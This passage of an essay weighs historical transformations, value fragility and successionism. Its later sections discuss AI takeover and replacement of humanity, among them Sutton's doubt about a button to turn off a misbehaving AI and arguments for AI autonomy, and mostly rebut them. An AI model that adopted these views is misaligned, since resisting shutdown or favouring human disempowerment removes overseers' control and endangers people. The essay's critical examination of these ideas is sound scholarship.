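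These studies lasted from about an hour to a few months, and some tested systems that are now old. Boredom just after giving up an assistant may pass, and people may learn to ask for more unusual ideas. Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing something people value. Few drivers mind that they can't harness a horse, and the Polish result matters mainly because patients still need doctors who can find growths unaided. To learn whether people lose something lasting, researchers would have to follow them for many years, testing their skills and asking what they care about. Even then, value capture could hide the loss, because people who had come to care only about their output would say nothing was wrong.

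## What the agricultural and industrial revolutions did to those who lived through them

Nobody has followed users of AI for long enough to see lasting effects, but the records of the agricultural and industrial revolutions cover many generations. People often cite these revolutions as grounds for confidence, since they also ended earlier worlds and most of us are glad they did. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), an article from the American technology think tank ITIF, treats as fact that the great technological advances of the last two hundred years did not lead to widespread job losses, instability or diminished human worth. That may be a fair description of the eventual outcome, but the evidence on how the first few generations fared is much less encouraging.

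### Farmers' bones

Where farming began, nobody lived through the whole change. People in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, were baking bread over 14,000 years ago, lived in larger permanent settlements by 11,000 years ago, and still depended partly on hunting 2,000 years later. Elsewhere the change was faster. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) reports that farming spread through southern Europe between about 8,000 and 7,500 years ago, and that in Britain farmers from the continent seem to have replaced the foragers.

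These people left no writing, so archaeologists judge their health from their skeletons. Children who are hungry or often ill grow less, so adult height is a rough record of childhood diet and health. Illness can also leave bands of thin enamel on the teeth and small holes in the skull or the roof of the eye sockets. Since the 1980s, most studies have found that early farmers were shorter than foragers and had more of these marks. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling height in 14 analyses, from every inhabited continent except Australia. The usual explanation, which *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* summarises, is that farmers ate a narrower range of foods, risked famine when crops failed, and caught more infections because they lived in settled communities.

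But early farmers may have been short partly because they had different ancestors. Farming reached much of Europe with migrants, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that European foragers had genes for greater height than the farmers who followed them. To separate the effect of genes from other causes, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, estimated from their bones, with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to these predictions, people from the Neolithic, the period when farming arrived, were 3.8 cm shorter than earlier people. After adjusting for broader differences in ancestry, the gap was 2.8 cm, which could easily be chance. The samples were also small. An earlier version of the study, by Marciniak and colleagues,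 included only 24 people from before farming.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. Stock and colleagues measured 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions and found that in most regions average height had begun to fall before people farmed. It was lowest between 8,000 and 6,000 years ago. In the Levant and China, where people domesticated local plants over thousands of years, height stayed fairly stable afterwards. It fell in South Asia and rose in central and northern Europe, where people had taken up dairying. So farming can't fully explain the decline, and its effects probably depended on how suddenly it arrived and how well the crops suited the place.

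Small bodies may not mean poor health. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, found that the population grew as farming arrived. It suggests that women had children closer together, and that their bodies put energy into reproduction that might otherwise have gone into growth. If so, farming may have made the world better on the total view, even if it made each life worse, because many more people lived.

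### Whether skeletons are a fair sample

A cemetery contains only people who died, and at any given age they were likely to be sicker than those who lived on. Archaeologists call this problem the osteological paradox. *From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) explains that bones take time to react to disease, so a mark of disease on a skeleton shows that the person survived it for at least a while.

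Suppose an illness strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the hungry village, 80 die within days, before their bones can change, and 20 survive with marked skulls. In the well-fed village, 20 die and 80 survive with marks. The healthier village therefore leaves four times as many marked skeletons. Height can mislead in a similar way, because if the weakest children died young, the remaining adults might be taller on average. Some of the foragers' apparent good health could therefore come from harsher conditions, though nobody knows how much.

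Researchers can test what these marks mean by looking for them in living people. Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, examined skull scans of 375 Tsimane adults, who live by farming, fishing and hunting in the Bolivian Amazon. About 6 percent had holes in the roof of the eye socket. Those adults had weaker immune systems by several measures and a higher risk of tuberculosis, but no more of the other diagnosed respiratory diseases. Holes elsewhere in the skull, which 12 percent had, predicted much less about health. Neither kind was linked to anaemia in these adults, though archaeologists have traditionally read both as signs of it. The eye-socket holes are therefore some evidence about health, but weaker evidence than many accounts of early farming have assumed.

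Farming may also have left people with less leisure. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* reports that present-day farmers are sometimes more active than foragers and that their children generally start work earlier. Agta people in the Philippines who spend more time farming have less time to sit and rest. But today's foragers often live on land that farmers didn't want, so they may be a poor guide to the foragers of 10,000 years ago.

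The first farmers in much of Europe probably had somewhat harder childhoods than the foragers before them, but the evidence is too weak to show that farming made life worse everywhere. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from central and southeastern Europe and described impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery, or 240 generations at 25 years each.

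### Engels' pause

Written records make the British industrial revolution easier to study. In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) gave that name to the decades when wages lagged far behind output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

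Allen thinks the pause was part of how growth happened. New machines made capital more profitable, and its yearly return rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved much of their profit and bought more machines. Wages began to rise with output only when the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology. If he is right, the profits that workers didn't share helped pay for their grandchildren's prosperity, without anyone having asked the workers.

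*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) repeated the comparison with better figures for national output and found a smaller gap between output and earnings. By 1840, output per worker was 44 percent higher than in 1770, and real earnings were 27 percent higher. Labour's share of national income hardly fell. Profits took a growing share, mostly at the expense of landowners rather than workers.

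Other economists think workers did even better. The estimates differ mainly because historians disagree about what people earned and what food, housing and clothes cost. Crafts sets out the main estimates, by Charles Feinstein, Allen, Jane Humphries with Jacob Weisdorf, and Gregory Clark.

| Estimate | Rise in real earnings, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18% |
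| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Neither Allen nor Crafts sees a good reason to prefer Clark's figures. But even by his figures, workers gained only about 0.6 percent a year, which few of them could have noticed from one year to the next.

Whether that was disappointing depends on what would have happened otherwise. From 1770 to 1820 the population grew by 1.13 percent a year, and Crafts cites estimates that the older economy could have supported growth of a little under 0.5 percent a year without wages falling. He calculates that in earlier times, population growth this fast would have cut real wages by about 25 percent. Instead, they rose by 12 percent. *When Did Growth Begin?* also attributes the stagnation to population growth. On this view, workers were barely better off than their grandparents but much better off than they would have been without industry, assuming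 that the population would have grown as fast anyway.

Averages also hide people whose lives the new machines ruined. Handloom weavers did very well at first, because spinning machines gave them cheap yarn. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, and their numbers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. But as power looms spread, their pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, though prices were higher than in 1770. By 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left, so someone who learned the trade at its peak would have seen it decline for most of their working life.

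### Hours, heights and deaths in the cities

A wage series doesn't show how many hours people worked. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth estimated working time from court records, in which witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing when a crime took place. He concluded that people worked considerably more hours by 1830 than in the mid-eighteenth century, partly because they stopped taking Mondays and religious holidays off. Someone who earned 12 percent more by working 20 percent more hours would earn about 7 percent less per hour.

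Heights suggest that children suffered. Roderick Floud and his colleagues concluded from army records that British men born around 1850 were shorter than men born in the 1820s, even though wages had risen. But soldiers were volunteers, and Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz have argued that taller and healthier men stopped enlisting when civilian jobs improved. If so, the soldiers, like the skeletons, may not have been typical, and their average height could have fallen even if the population's didn't.

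The most serious evidence of harm comes from the cities. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in the largest provincial cities was about 30 in the 1830s and 1840s, roughly ten years below the national average and lower than in the same cities in the 1820s. Crowding and filthy water killed very large numbers of young children. Most British workers were not factory hands (textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4 percent of them in 1851), but anyone who moved to Manchester or Liverpool for better pay was exposed to the diseases there.

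Real earnings in Britain were about 50% higher in 1850 than in 1770, according to the figures Crafts uses. Life expectancy in the big cities didn't clearly pass its 1820s level until about the 1870s. So it took roughly three generations before ordinary workers were clearly better paid, and about four before those in the cities were also living longer. These British figures leave out the enslaved people in the American South who grew most of the cotton for British mills, and whose lives did not improve as demand grew.

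### The gains that followed

The later gains were enormous. In 1800, global life expectancy at birth was about 30 years, and around two in five children died before they were five. Life expectancy is now about 73, and roughly one child in 27 dies that young. Average income has risen more than tenfold after adjusting for prices. Most parents in history buried at least one child, which most parents today will never have to do. Anyone who regrets the industrial revolution as a whole has to explain what would have been worth keeping if it meant giving up these gains.

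Vaccines, sewers and the discovery that germs cause disease saved many of the children, and people could in principle have had some of these without factories. But it's hard to imagine a poor farming society paying for them on a similar scale.

### Whether this history is reassuring

Some people who work on AI, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that it is a normal technology and compare it with the industrial revolution. A pessimist can accept the comparison and draw a gloomy conclusion from it:

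1. Farming and industry are the best precedents for a technology that changes almost everything.
2. In both cases, most of the people affected first were worse off.
3. The benefits were real, but came after those people were dead.
4. So even if AI turns out well in the end, we should expect a period in which it does more harm than good.

The second premise is too strong. The skeletal evidence is ambiguous, and the average British worker's pay rose, though slowly. The record better supports a weaker premise, that the first few generations gained little and some of them lost terribly. That still counts against the view that earlier transformations were good for everyone.

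One objection is that the pessimist has picked the worst examples. Vaccination and clean water helped people almost at once, and electricity and telephones did little harm compared with the arrival of factories. The pessimist can reply that vaccines act directly on health, whereas a technology that changes how people produce things or organise themselves tends to help those who already have power. This is plausible, and it makes AI look more like the steam engine than a vaccine. But electricity also changed production, so the distinction doesn't explain every case.

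As others point out, some of the harm wasn't new. Big cities had been deadly since ancient Rome, and poor children had always worked. But industry drew far more people into the cities, so it exposed more of them to that old harm.

The most hopeful objection is that modern institutions are better. Oil has damaged the politics of many poor countries, but Norway has managed its oil well, and a rich democracy with unemployment insurance and safety regulators might do the same with AI. Britain's experience offers some support, since sewers and public health laws eventually made its cities safer. But Parliament passed the most important of those laws in 1875, long after the damage had become obvious, and a faster transformation would leave less time to respond.

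One could also hope that AI would make people worse off for only a few years, since farming may have done so to some people for thousands of years and industry for less than a century. But two cases are far too few to establish a trend, and a few years would be long enough for a war or an engineered pandemic. The handloom weavers, who in 1805 had good reason to think that machines had made them rich, also show that early results can mislead.

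Crafts goes further and argues that the industrial revolution is not a useful precedent for sudden losses of work, because productivity grew so slowly. Between 1770 and 1830 output per worker rose by less than 0.4 percent a year, and steam contributed almost nothing to growth before 1830. If AI raised productivity many times faster, we could not learn much about what to expect from the pause or the recovery.

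### Who is left to give the verdict

People alive today mostly descend from those who survived these changes. If Stock and colleagues are right, few of us in Britain descend from the foragers whom the farmers replaced, so those of us who say that farming was worth it are largely the farmers' descendants. Suppose ten peoples face a transformation, four disappear, and the descendants of the other six are all glad it happened. A survey would find unanimous approval, because the four peoples that lost most have nobody left to answer it. Love and attachment can also make later generations too approving, but the survey would still leave out those four peoples even if every survivor judged perfectly.

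The same reasoning applies to extinction. If an earlier transformation had wiped out humanity, there would be no historians to count it as a failure. Anyone who looks back will find that their ancestors survived every previous upheaval, however dangerous it was. So survival alone is weak evidence that transformations are safe. Near misses are better evidence of the risk, because people live to record them.

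There are also very few cases to learn from. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), assuming every possible success rate seemed equally likely beforehand. If farming and industry both count as successes, the chance that a third transformation goes well is 3/4. One more success would raise it only to 4/5. Even this generous reading of history leaves a substantial chance of failure, and the missing historians mean that the reading is probably too generous.

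It isn't clear that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were two separate successes. In 1750, after some ten thousand years of farming, life expectancy in England was under 40, perhaps not much above that of the healthiest foragers anthropologists have studied. Most of the gains that make farming look worthwhile today came with industry and modern medicine, so the two revolutions are closer to one long change that happened to end well. The number of failures also depends on whose history we count. The expansion that made New York rich also ended the Crow's way of life, and we find far more failures if we count each people separately than if we look only at the average.

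### What a record of lost culture would look like

Wages and life expectancy can't measure everything people lost. When landowners enclosed common land, a labourer's wage might stay the same while his family lost the pasture for their cow. When a weaver left his cottage for a mill, the statistics recorded his pay but not the loss of his freedom to decide when to start work. Nobody kept yearly figures for how many people could thatch a roof or still believed what their grandparents had believed. An account that includes the gains but omits these losses will make almost any transformation look better than it was, though nobody can say by how much.

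Languages are an exception, because linguists have counted them and their speakers. David Harmon and Jonathan Loh built an index of linguistic diversity by tracking whether each of 1,500 sampled languages had a rising or falling share of the world's speakers. Between 1970 and 2005 the index fell by 20 percent. For indigenous languages it fell by more than 60 percent in the Americas and about 30 percent in the Pacific, including Australia.

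The world's population grew so much in that period that a language with a constant number of speakers would have lost over 40 percent of its share. The index therefore shows that small languages are losing share to big ones, but not how many of them are dying out.

Lindell Bromham and colleagues (2022) studied threats to languages using data on 6,511 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. They estimated that, unless people do more to protect them, languages will be disappearing at a rate of at least one a month within 40 years, and more than 1,500 could be gone by the end of the century. They also found that languages were in greater danger where there were more roads and where people spent more years at school. Roads make it easier to move away, and lessons are often in the national language, though the study doesn't prove that roads or schools cause language loss. A development report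 would count both only as progress. In Val Camonica, for example, it would list the road to the summer pastures as a transport improvement and leave out the place names that young people stopped using.

A count of lost languages doesn't measure how bad each loss is, because it gives the same weight to a language with a large body of oral poetry as to one that differs only slightly from its neighbour. Many parents choose to raise their children in a bigger language so that the children can get better jobs, and the children may be glad of it. But children who grow up without their grandparents' language usually can't tell what was in their grandparents' stories and jokes, so their gladness is very weak evidence about what they have missed.

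## Whether a small change in values loses most of the future's worth

A family can lose its language in two generations and still keep most of what it cares about, but some people who write about AI worry that even a small change in values themselves could make the future almost worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, gave the best-known version of this claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human morals reliably and in detail, along with the "metamorals" by which people revise them.

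Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't mind repetition. It might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care what causes them, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure that such a mind is possible. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of qualities, and losing any one of these qualities would remove most of the future's expected value.

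Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent mind need not see endless repetition as pointless, because boredom is a quirk of human evolution. Any agent with a goal has to explore to find the best option, but an agent that cared only about the goal would then stop exploring and repeat the best option it had found. It would judge the repetition by its own goal and see nothing wrong. Competition might keep it exploring, but only as a way to stay ahead.

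Other critics say it is narrow-minded to want the future to resemble us. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose life stories he could never understand. But he thinks that such a galaxy will exist only if something wants it to, and that the taste for variety is itself a human value. His standard example of a mind without this taste is a "paperclip maximizer", which turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

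The claim is very plausible if the value lost is consciousness, since it's hard to see what would be good about a universe that nobody experiences. It is less plausible if the value lost is the avoidance of boredom. A future that repeats a single blissful experience forever sounds dull, but most people would still prefer it to a universe full of paperclips.

It is also unclear whether real mistakes would remove a whole component. Katja Grace makes this objection in a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*. Someone could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose hardly looks human, yet programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. This is good evidence about things a machine can learn from millions of examples, but weaker evidence about futures very unlike the present, since there are no examples of those.

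### Components that multiply and components that add up

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's "Better Futures" series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend a related claim that doesn't depend on a rogue machine. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves more than half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach, and argue that few futures would qualify unless people deliberately aimed at the best outcome.

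Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war, little suffering and a restored natural world. Even this world could miss most of the available value without its inhabitants noticing. They might own digital minds as property when those minds deserve better, or give them votes and find that their fast-growing populations decide everything. They might fill the world with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship matter too, or pursue knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know the right answers, and they think there is often no safe choice that every reasonable moral view would accept.

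They suggest that one flaw could do so much damage because the future's value may be the product of several factors. In a simple version, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while one that beats 99.9% of them is worth 0.48.

The result depends on multiplying the scores of a future's components. Suppose there are ten components, such as health, freedom and friendship, each scored from 0 to 1. The table compares the product of the scores with their ordinary average and their geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product.

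| Scores of the ten components | Product | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Suppose a world scores 0.8 out of 1 on each of ten components of value. It achieves only 11 percent of the possible value if the scores are multiplied, but 80 percent if they are averaged. A geometric mean also gives 80 percent, but it falls to zero if any component is lost completely. Someone can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that losing a component completely would be fatal without thinking that small shortfalls are disastrous. His examples concern complete losses, so we can't use them to judge how good a world that scores 0.8 on everything would be.

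The product also depends on how finely we divide values into components. If we count family and friends as two components at 0.8 each instead of one, the product falls from 0.107 to 0.086, though nothing in the world has changed. Anyone who uses the model therefore needs a reason for counting ten components rather than five or fifty.

Researchers could tell the shapes apart by checking whether a component matters more when the others are in good condition. If wellbeing is a product of its components, losing your health lowers it more when you have a happy marriage, because health is multiplied by a larger number. If it is an average, the drop is the same whether or not the marriage is happy. Panel surveys like those that followed people before and after they became disabled could be used to test this. If happily married people lost less wellbeing, as many people would expect, that would be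 evidence against the product, at least for the components of a single life.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer two pieces of evidence for multiplying the factors that make a world good. The first is that wealth is distributed roughly as if it were the product of many causes, so people who do well on every cause end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. But this concerns how people get rich, not what makes a world good. The second is that someone whose life is going wonderfully except for chronic pain or severe depression may have a level of wellbeing closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. That seems right about depression, which spoils the enjoyment of everything else, but many other troubles don't have this effect.

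Gambles also test whether value is a product. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best future as more than twice as good as another if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction is better than getting the other for certain. So if value is a product, people should give up a guaranteed world that scores 0.8 on everything for a 12 percent chance of the best world and an 88 percent chance of extinction. Hardly anyone would agree to this. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and suggest that our intuitions mislead us because we always imagine that the next improvement will bring nearly everything we need. People may also refuse the gamble because they can't bear to risk everyone's death, regardless of how good the two worlds are. Still, their refusal is some evidence that value doesn't fall this steeply when a world is slightly worse on everything.

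### What counts as the maximum

Much of the narrowness comes from the size of the maximum. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On a view that counts value in proportion to the resources people use well, even an ideal society would fail the test if it filled only the Milky Way, because it would achieve one 20-billionth of the best possible value.

On other views, value has an upper limit, so a modest civilisation could get close to the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most of these views still make it hard to achieve most of the possible value. If good and bad things each have their own limit, a civilisation spread across many galaxies could miss out on most value because of a single star system's worth of misery. If the limit instead applies to the good minus the bad, a wide range of futures could come close to the maximum. But then a world with a million galaxies of happiness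 and a million of misery is worth nothing, and adding one happy star system gives it most of the value a world can have, which is hard to believe.

These are fair objections to particular formulas, but they don't show that ordinary good futures are bad. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the maximum possible value must be barren or hollow. Our own world with all the pain removed might be such a future. People who would be delighted with that world may reasonably care more about reaching it than about how far it falls short of a universe they can't imagine.

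### Whether people would reach the best future anyway

A narrow target isn't always hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, considers whether people would similarly aim at the best future.

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. The essay gives this agreement little weight, because those goods are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. For example, a life designed for the most pleasure might become featureless bliss with hardly any preferences, which would horrify someone who thinks wellbeing means getting what you want. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart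 as they do more, just as two walkers who start together are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

The record of moral progress is encouraging, but our values came out of that history, so we would expect it to seem to have led in the right direction. Some of the progress also happened because mistreated people protested. Chickens can't protest, and engineers might design digital minds that never complain.

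Forethought adds a dilemma: if there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien to most people that few would act on them, and if there are none, nothing will draw people with different starting points to exactly the same view. But this matters only if people need to agree exactly. Someone who thinks value is closer to an average can expect rough agreement to be enough.

Compromise looks more promising. If most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and a few total utilitarians want to fill all the other galaxies with happy beings, both groups can have nearly everything they want. Compromise is harder when both sides want the same thing for incompatible purposes, like worshippers of rival gods. Threats can also undermine it, as when someone who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat them unless an animal lover pays. MacAskill once thought that if humanity survives,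 the future would on average achieve less than 1 percent of its potential. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent because of these arguments, though these figures are little more than educated guesses.

### Why the worry doesn't stop at machines

Carlsmith points out that the reasoning behind fragility applies to people as well. He doesn't endorse the argument that results, which runs roughly as follows:

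1. If a powerful agent pursues values slightly different from yours as hard as it can, the result will be nearly worthless by your standards.
2. Other people's values differ slightly from yours, and would still differ after careful reflection.
3. Somebody will eventually shape the whole future by pursuing their values as hard as they can.
4. So unless that person is you, the future will be nearly worthless by your standards.

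If a small change in values would lose most of the future's worth, even your own later self might be a danger, since reading a book or falling in love could change your values a little, and your descendants would be a greater danger.

The opening premise usually rests on an idea called extremal Goodhart. Two standards can agree about ordinary cases but disagree about the outcome someone finds by searching a vast range of possibilities for the highest score on one of them. The blogger Scott Alexander notes that utilitarians and religious moralists both think we should give to the poor. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality might have everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

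Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would produce a future far better than paperclips, and it is hard to disagree. Someone who believes that a small change in values loses most of the future's worth then has to explain why the differences between people's values would not do the same. They could say that people's values would converge after reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. They could also deny that small differences matter so much, but then they have less reason to fear a machine whose values are slightly wrong.

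The better answer rejects the idea that one agent will shape everything. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because nobody is powerful enough to ignore everyone else. On this view, the danger from AI depends largely on the balance of power. One of Carlsmith's readers adds that when the population grows from 800 million to 8 billion, each person's share of power falls to a tenth, yet most of us don't think we'd be better off with the smaller population. But the newcomers were people who needed their neighbours. Carlsmith warns that many powerful machines would be little better than one if they cared nothing for humans and had no use for anything humans could offer.

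### Descendants with different values

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also thinks that our descendants' values will differ greatly from ours, but he concludes that we should worry less about machines. His argument in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* (2023) has three premises:

1. Culture can change people's values and behaviour a great deal.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy.
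3. Within the next century or so, technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster.
4. So our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, even without AI.

If this happens soon enough, he adds, those descendants will live alongside us and be more powerful than we are. Hanson complains that people hold AI to a standard that human descendants would never have met. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay that Panickssery (2023) excerpts, he attributes the fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he urges us to free our artificial descendants to choose what they will become.

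Hanson's premises support the conclusion that our descendants will disagree with us about a great deal, but not that their values will be unrelated to ours. All the cultural change he describes happened among people with nearly the same bodies and brains. If each generation had kept only 95 percent of the previous one's values, we would share less than a quarter of the values of our devout villager from 1300, who lived about 29 generations ago. The real overlap is surely greater, because the villager too would have loved his children, hated pain and enjoyed a joke. Hanson asks whether it can matter so much that machines come from "metal and math" instead of from parents. It matters a great deal if our bodies are what keeps human values from drifting without limit. He could answer that people may soon redesign their brains, which would make his comparison much stronger.

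A reader objected that Hanson had not mentioned that everyone dies in the AI scenario. Hanson's list of differences does mention that a world taken over by a single AI would be less likely to respect the property of "obsolete humans", but this is a strangely mild way to describe extinction. He also replied that anyone who thinks AIs will be far less like us than our descendants must think those descendants are far less likely to kill the generations before them. He asked how sure people were of that, though most parents are fairly sure of it.

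More recently, Hanson has become worried about change himself. In his writing on cultural drift, he argues that there used to be many small cultures, and that those with harmful norms tended to die out. Now there are a few huge ones, their mistakes rarely lead to famine or conquest, and norms change quickly, so a whole civilisation can drift into habits that undermine it. He sees low birth rates as a sign of this. This worry is hard to reconcile with his advice to let our descendants choose for themselves, unless he judges values by whether they help a society last rather than by whether they resemble ours. But that standard isn't enough either, since a society of paperclip makers might last a very long time.

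### Whether inheritance is like replacement

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, draws the comparison with human generations most directly. In posts from 2024 collected in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he says he would be happy to give AIs some control of the future, just as he would give it to human children who don't share his exact values. He also points out that an asteroid would leave nothing behind, whereas AIs would take our place. With the point about generations spelled out, his argument is:

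1. Everyone now alive will die in the ordinary course of events, and people with somewhat different values will take over.
2. The deaths are bad, but they don't make the future worthless.
3. AIs would probably be conscious, and because they learn from what people have written, they would share many of our moral concepts.
4. So a future under AI control need not be much worse than one under the control of our descendants.

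Barnett expects AIs to get jobs, trade and seek legal rights. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he questions the common assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be our main goal, but he isn't saying that it would be fine for AIs to kill everyone.

Even if artificial minds could matter morally, which is a separate question, they could share our concepts without sharing our values, just as a swindler understands honesty very well. As evidence that AIs would also care about the right things, Barnett cites GPT-4, a language model from 2023, which reasoned sensibly about strange moral cases it was unlikely to have seen in training. This is some evidence, but GPT-4 had very little power, and people who behave well with little power often behave worse when they gain more.

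According to *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible*, the blogger Nostalgebraist argues that every generation has accepted that it will die and leave the future to people it can't control. The post replies that those generations expected to leave the future to their children, and would have fought a plan in which all the children died too.

Ordinary inheritance also happens slowly. Only about one person in 130 dies each year, so newcomers grow up among people who hold the older values. Parents spend years teaching children what matters, and the children can argue back and later explain why they changed their minds. If people brought up AIs gradually in a similar way, and the AIs came to care about what their teachers cared about, Barnett's comparison would be a good one, but it fails for minds with unrelated values. Which kind people will build is an empirical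 question, and accepting our own children as successors doesn't help to answer it.

### The danger of keeping our mistakes

Some of our present values may be mistaken, so people may also fear a change in values that would be an improvement. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the beginning of farming, most people have lived in societies with evils such as slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishment. Often not even the victims saw that these practices were wrong. If a council of wise people had permanently set the world's values in 1700, it would probably have kept several of these practices.

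We may be making mistakes of the same kind. Tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People with other moral views see different catastrophes. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists point to the loss of species, and many religious believers think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith. These views can't all be right, but if any one is, most people today are badly wrong about something important.

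If value is fragile, such errors do great damage. If we are 90 percent likely to be right about each of ten components of value, and the errors are independent, the chance that we are right about all ten is only about 35 percent. Preserving our present values forever would therefore probably lose much of what the future could have been worth if value works like a product. If it works like an average, being completely wrong about one of the ten would lose at most a tenth of that worth. So the more fragile someone thinks value is, the more confident they need to be in present values before trying to make them permanent.

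Yudkowsky would say that he wants to preserve our ways of improving our values as well as the values themselves. He argues that we can't tell improvement from mere change without a standard, and that for now the only such standard is in human brains. This is a good reply to people who would let values change without trying to guide them. But our ways of improving our values may be faulty too. In the eighteenth century, devout Christians studied the same scriptures to learn what was right, and some became abolitionists while others went on defending slavery.

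*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports that MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could find its way to a near-best future, rather than trying to settle on an ideal society now. That seems wiser than fixing today's values, though people would still have to protect a few of them, such as tolerance and a willingness to listen to unwelcome arguments. Viatopia would also be easy to lose. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people might redesign their own and their children's preferences so that everyone was content with a mediocre world.

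## The replacement of humans by artificial successors

Matthew Barnett would let AIs inherit some control of the future. Successionists go further and hold that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity. Some want to bring this about, while others mainly think that nobody can prevent it.

### Who wants a successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec was an early advocate of replacing humans with machines. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him announcing that "this is the end", because our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by giving rise to machines that will replace us. He called the machines "the children of our minds" and expected them to flourish.

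Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training machines by trial, error and reward), also compares AIs with children. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When an interviewer asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was anything "sacred about human DNA". In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) suggests that AI may be the inevitable next step in the universe's development, and that we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

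He gave his reasons for thinking it inevitable in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Humanity has no shared government or outlook that could decide to stop.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.
5. So AIs, or people whom AI has enhanced, will succeed us.

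The fourth premise is doubtful within a species, since the cleverest people are seldom the most powerful, but the history of humans and chimpanzees supports it between species. Even if the argument shows that replacement is inevitable, that is no reason to welcome it, since death is also inevitable and most people still put it off for as long as they can.

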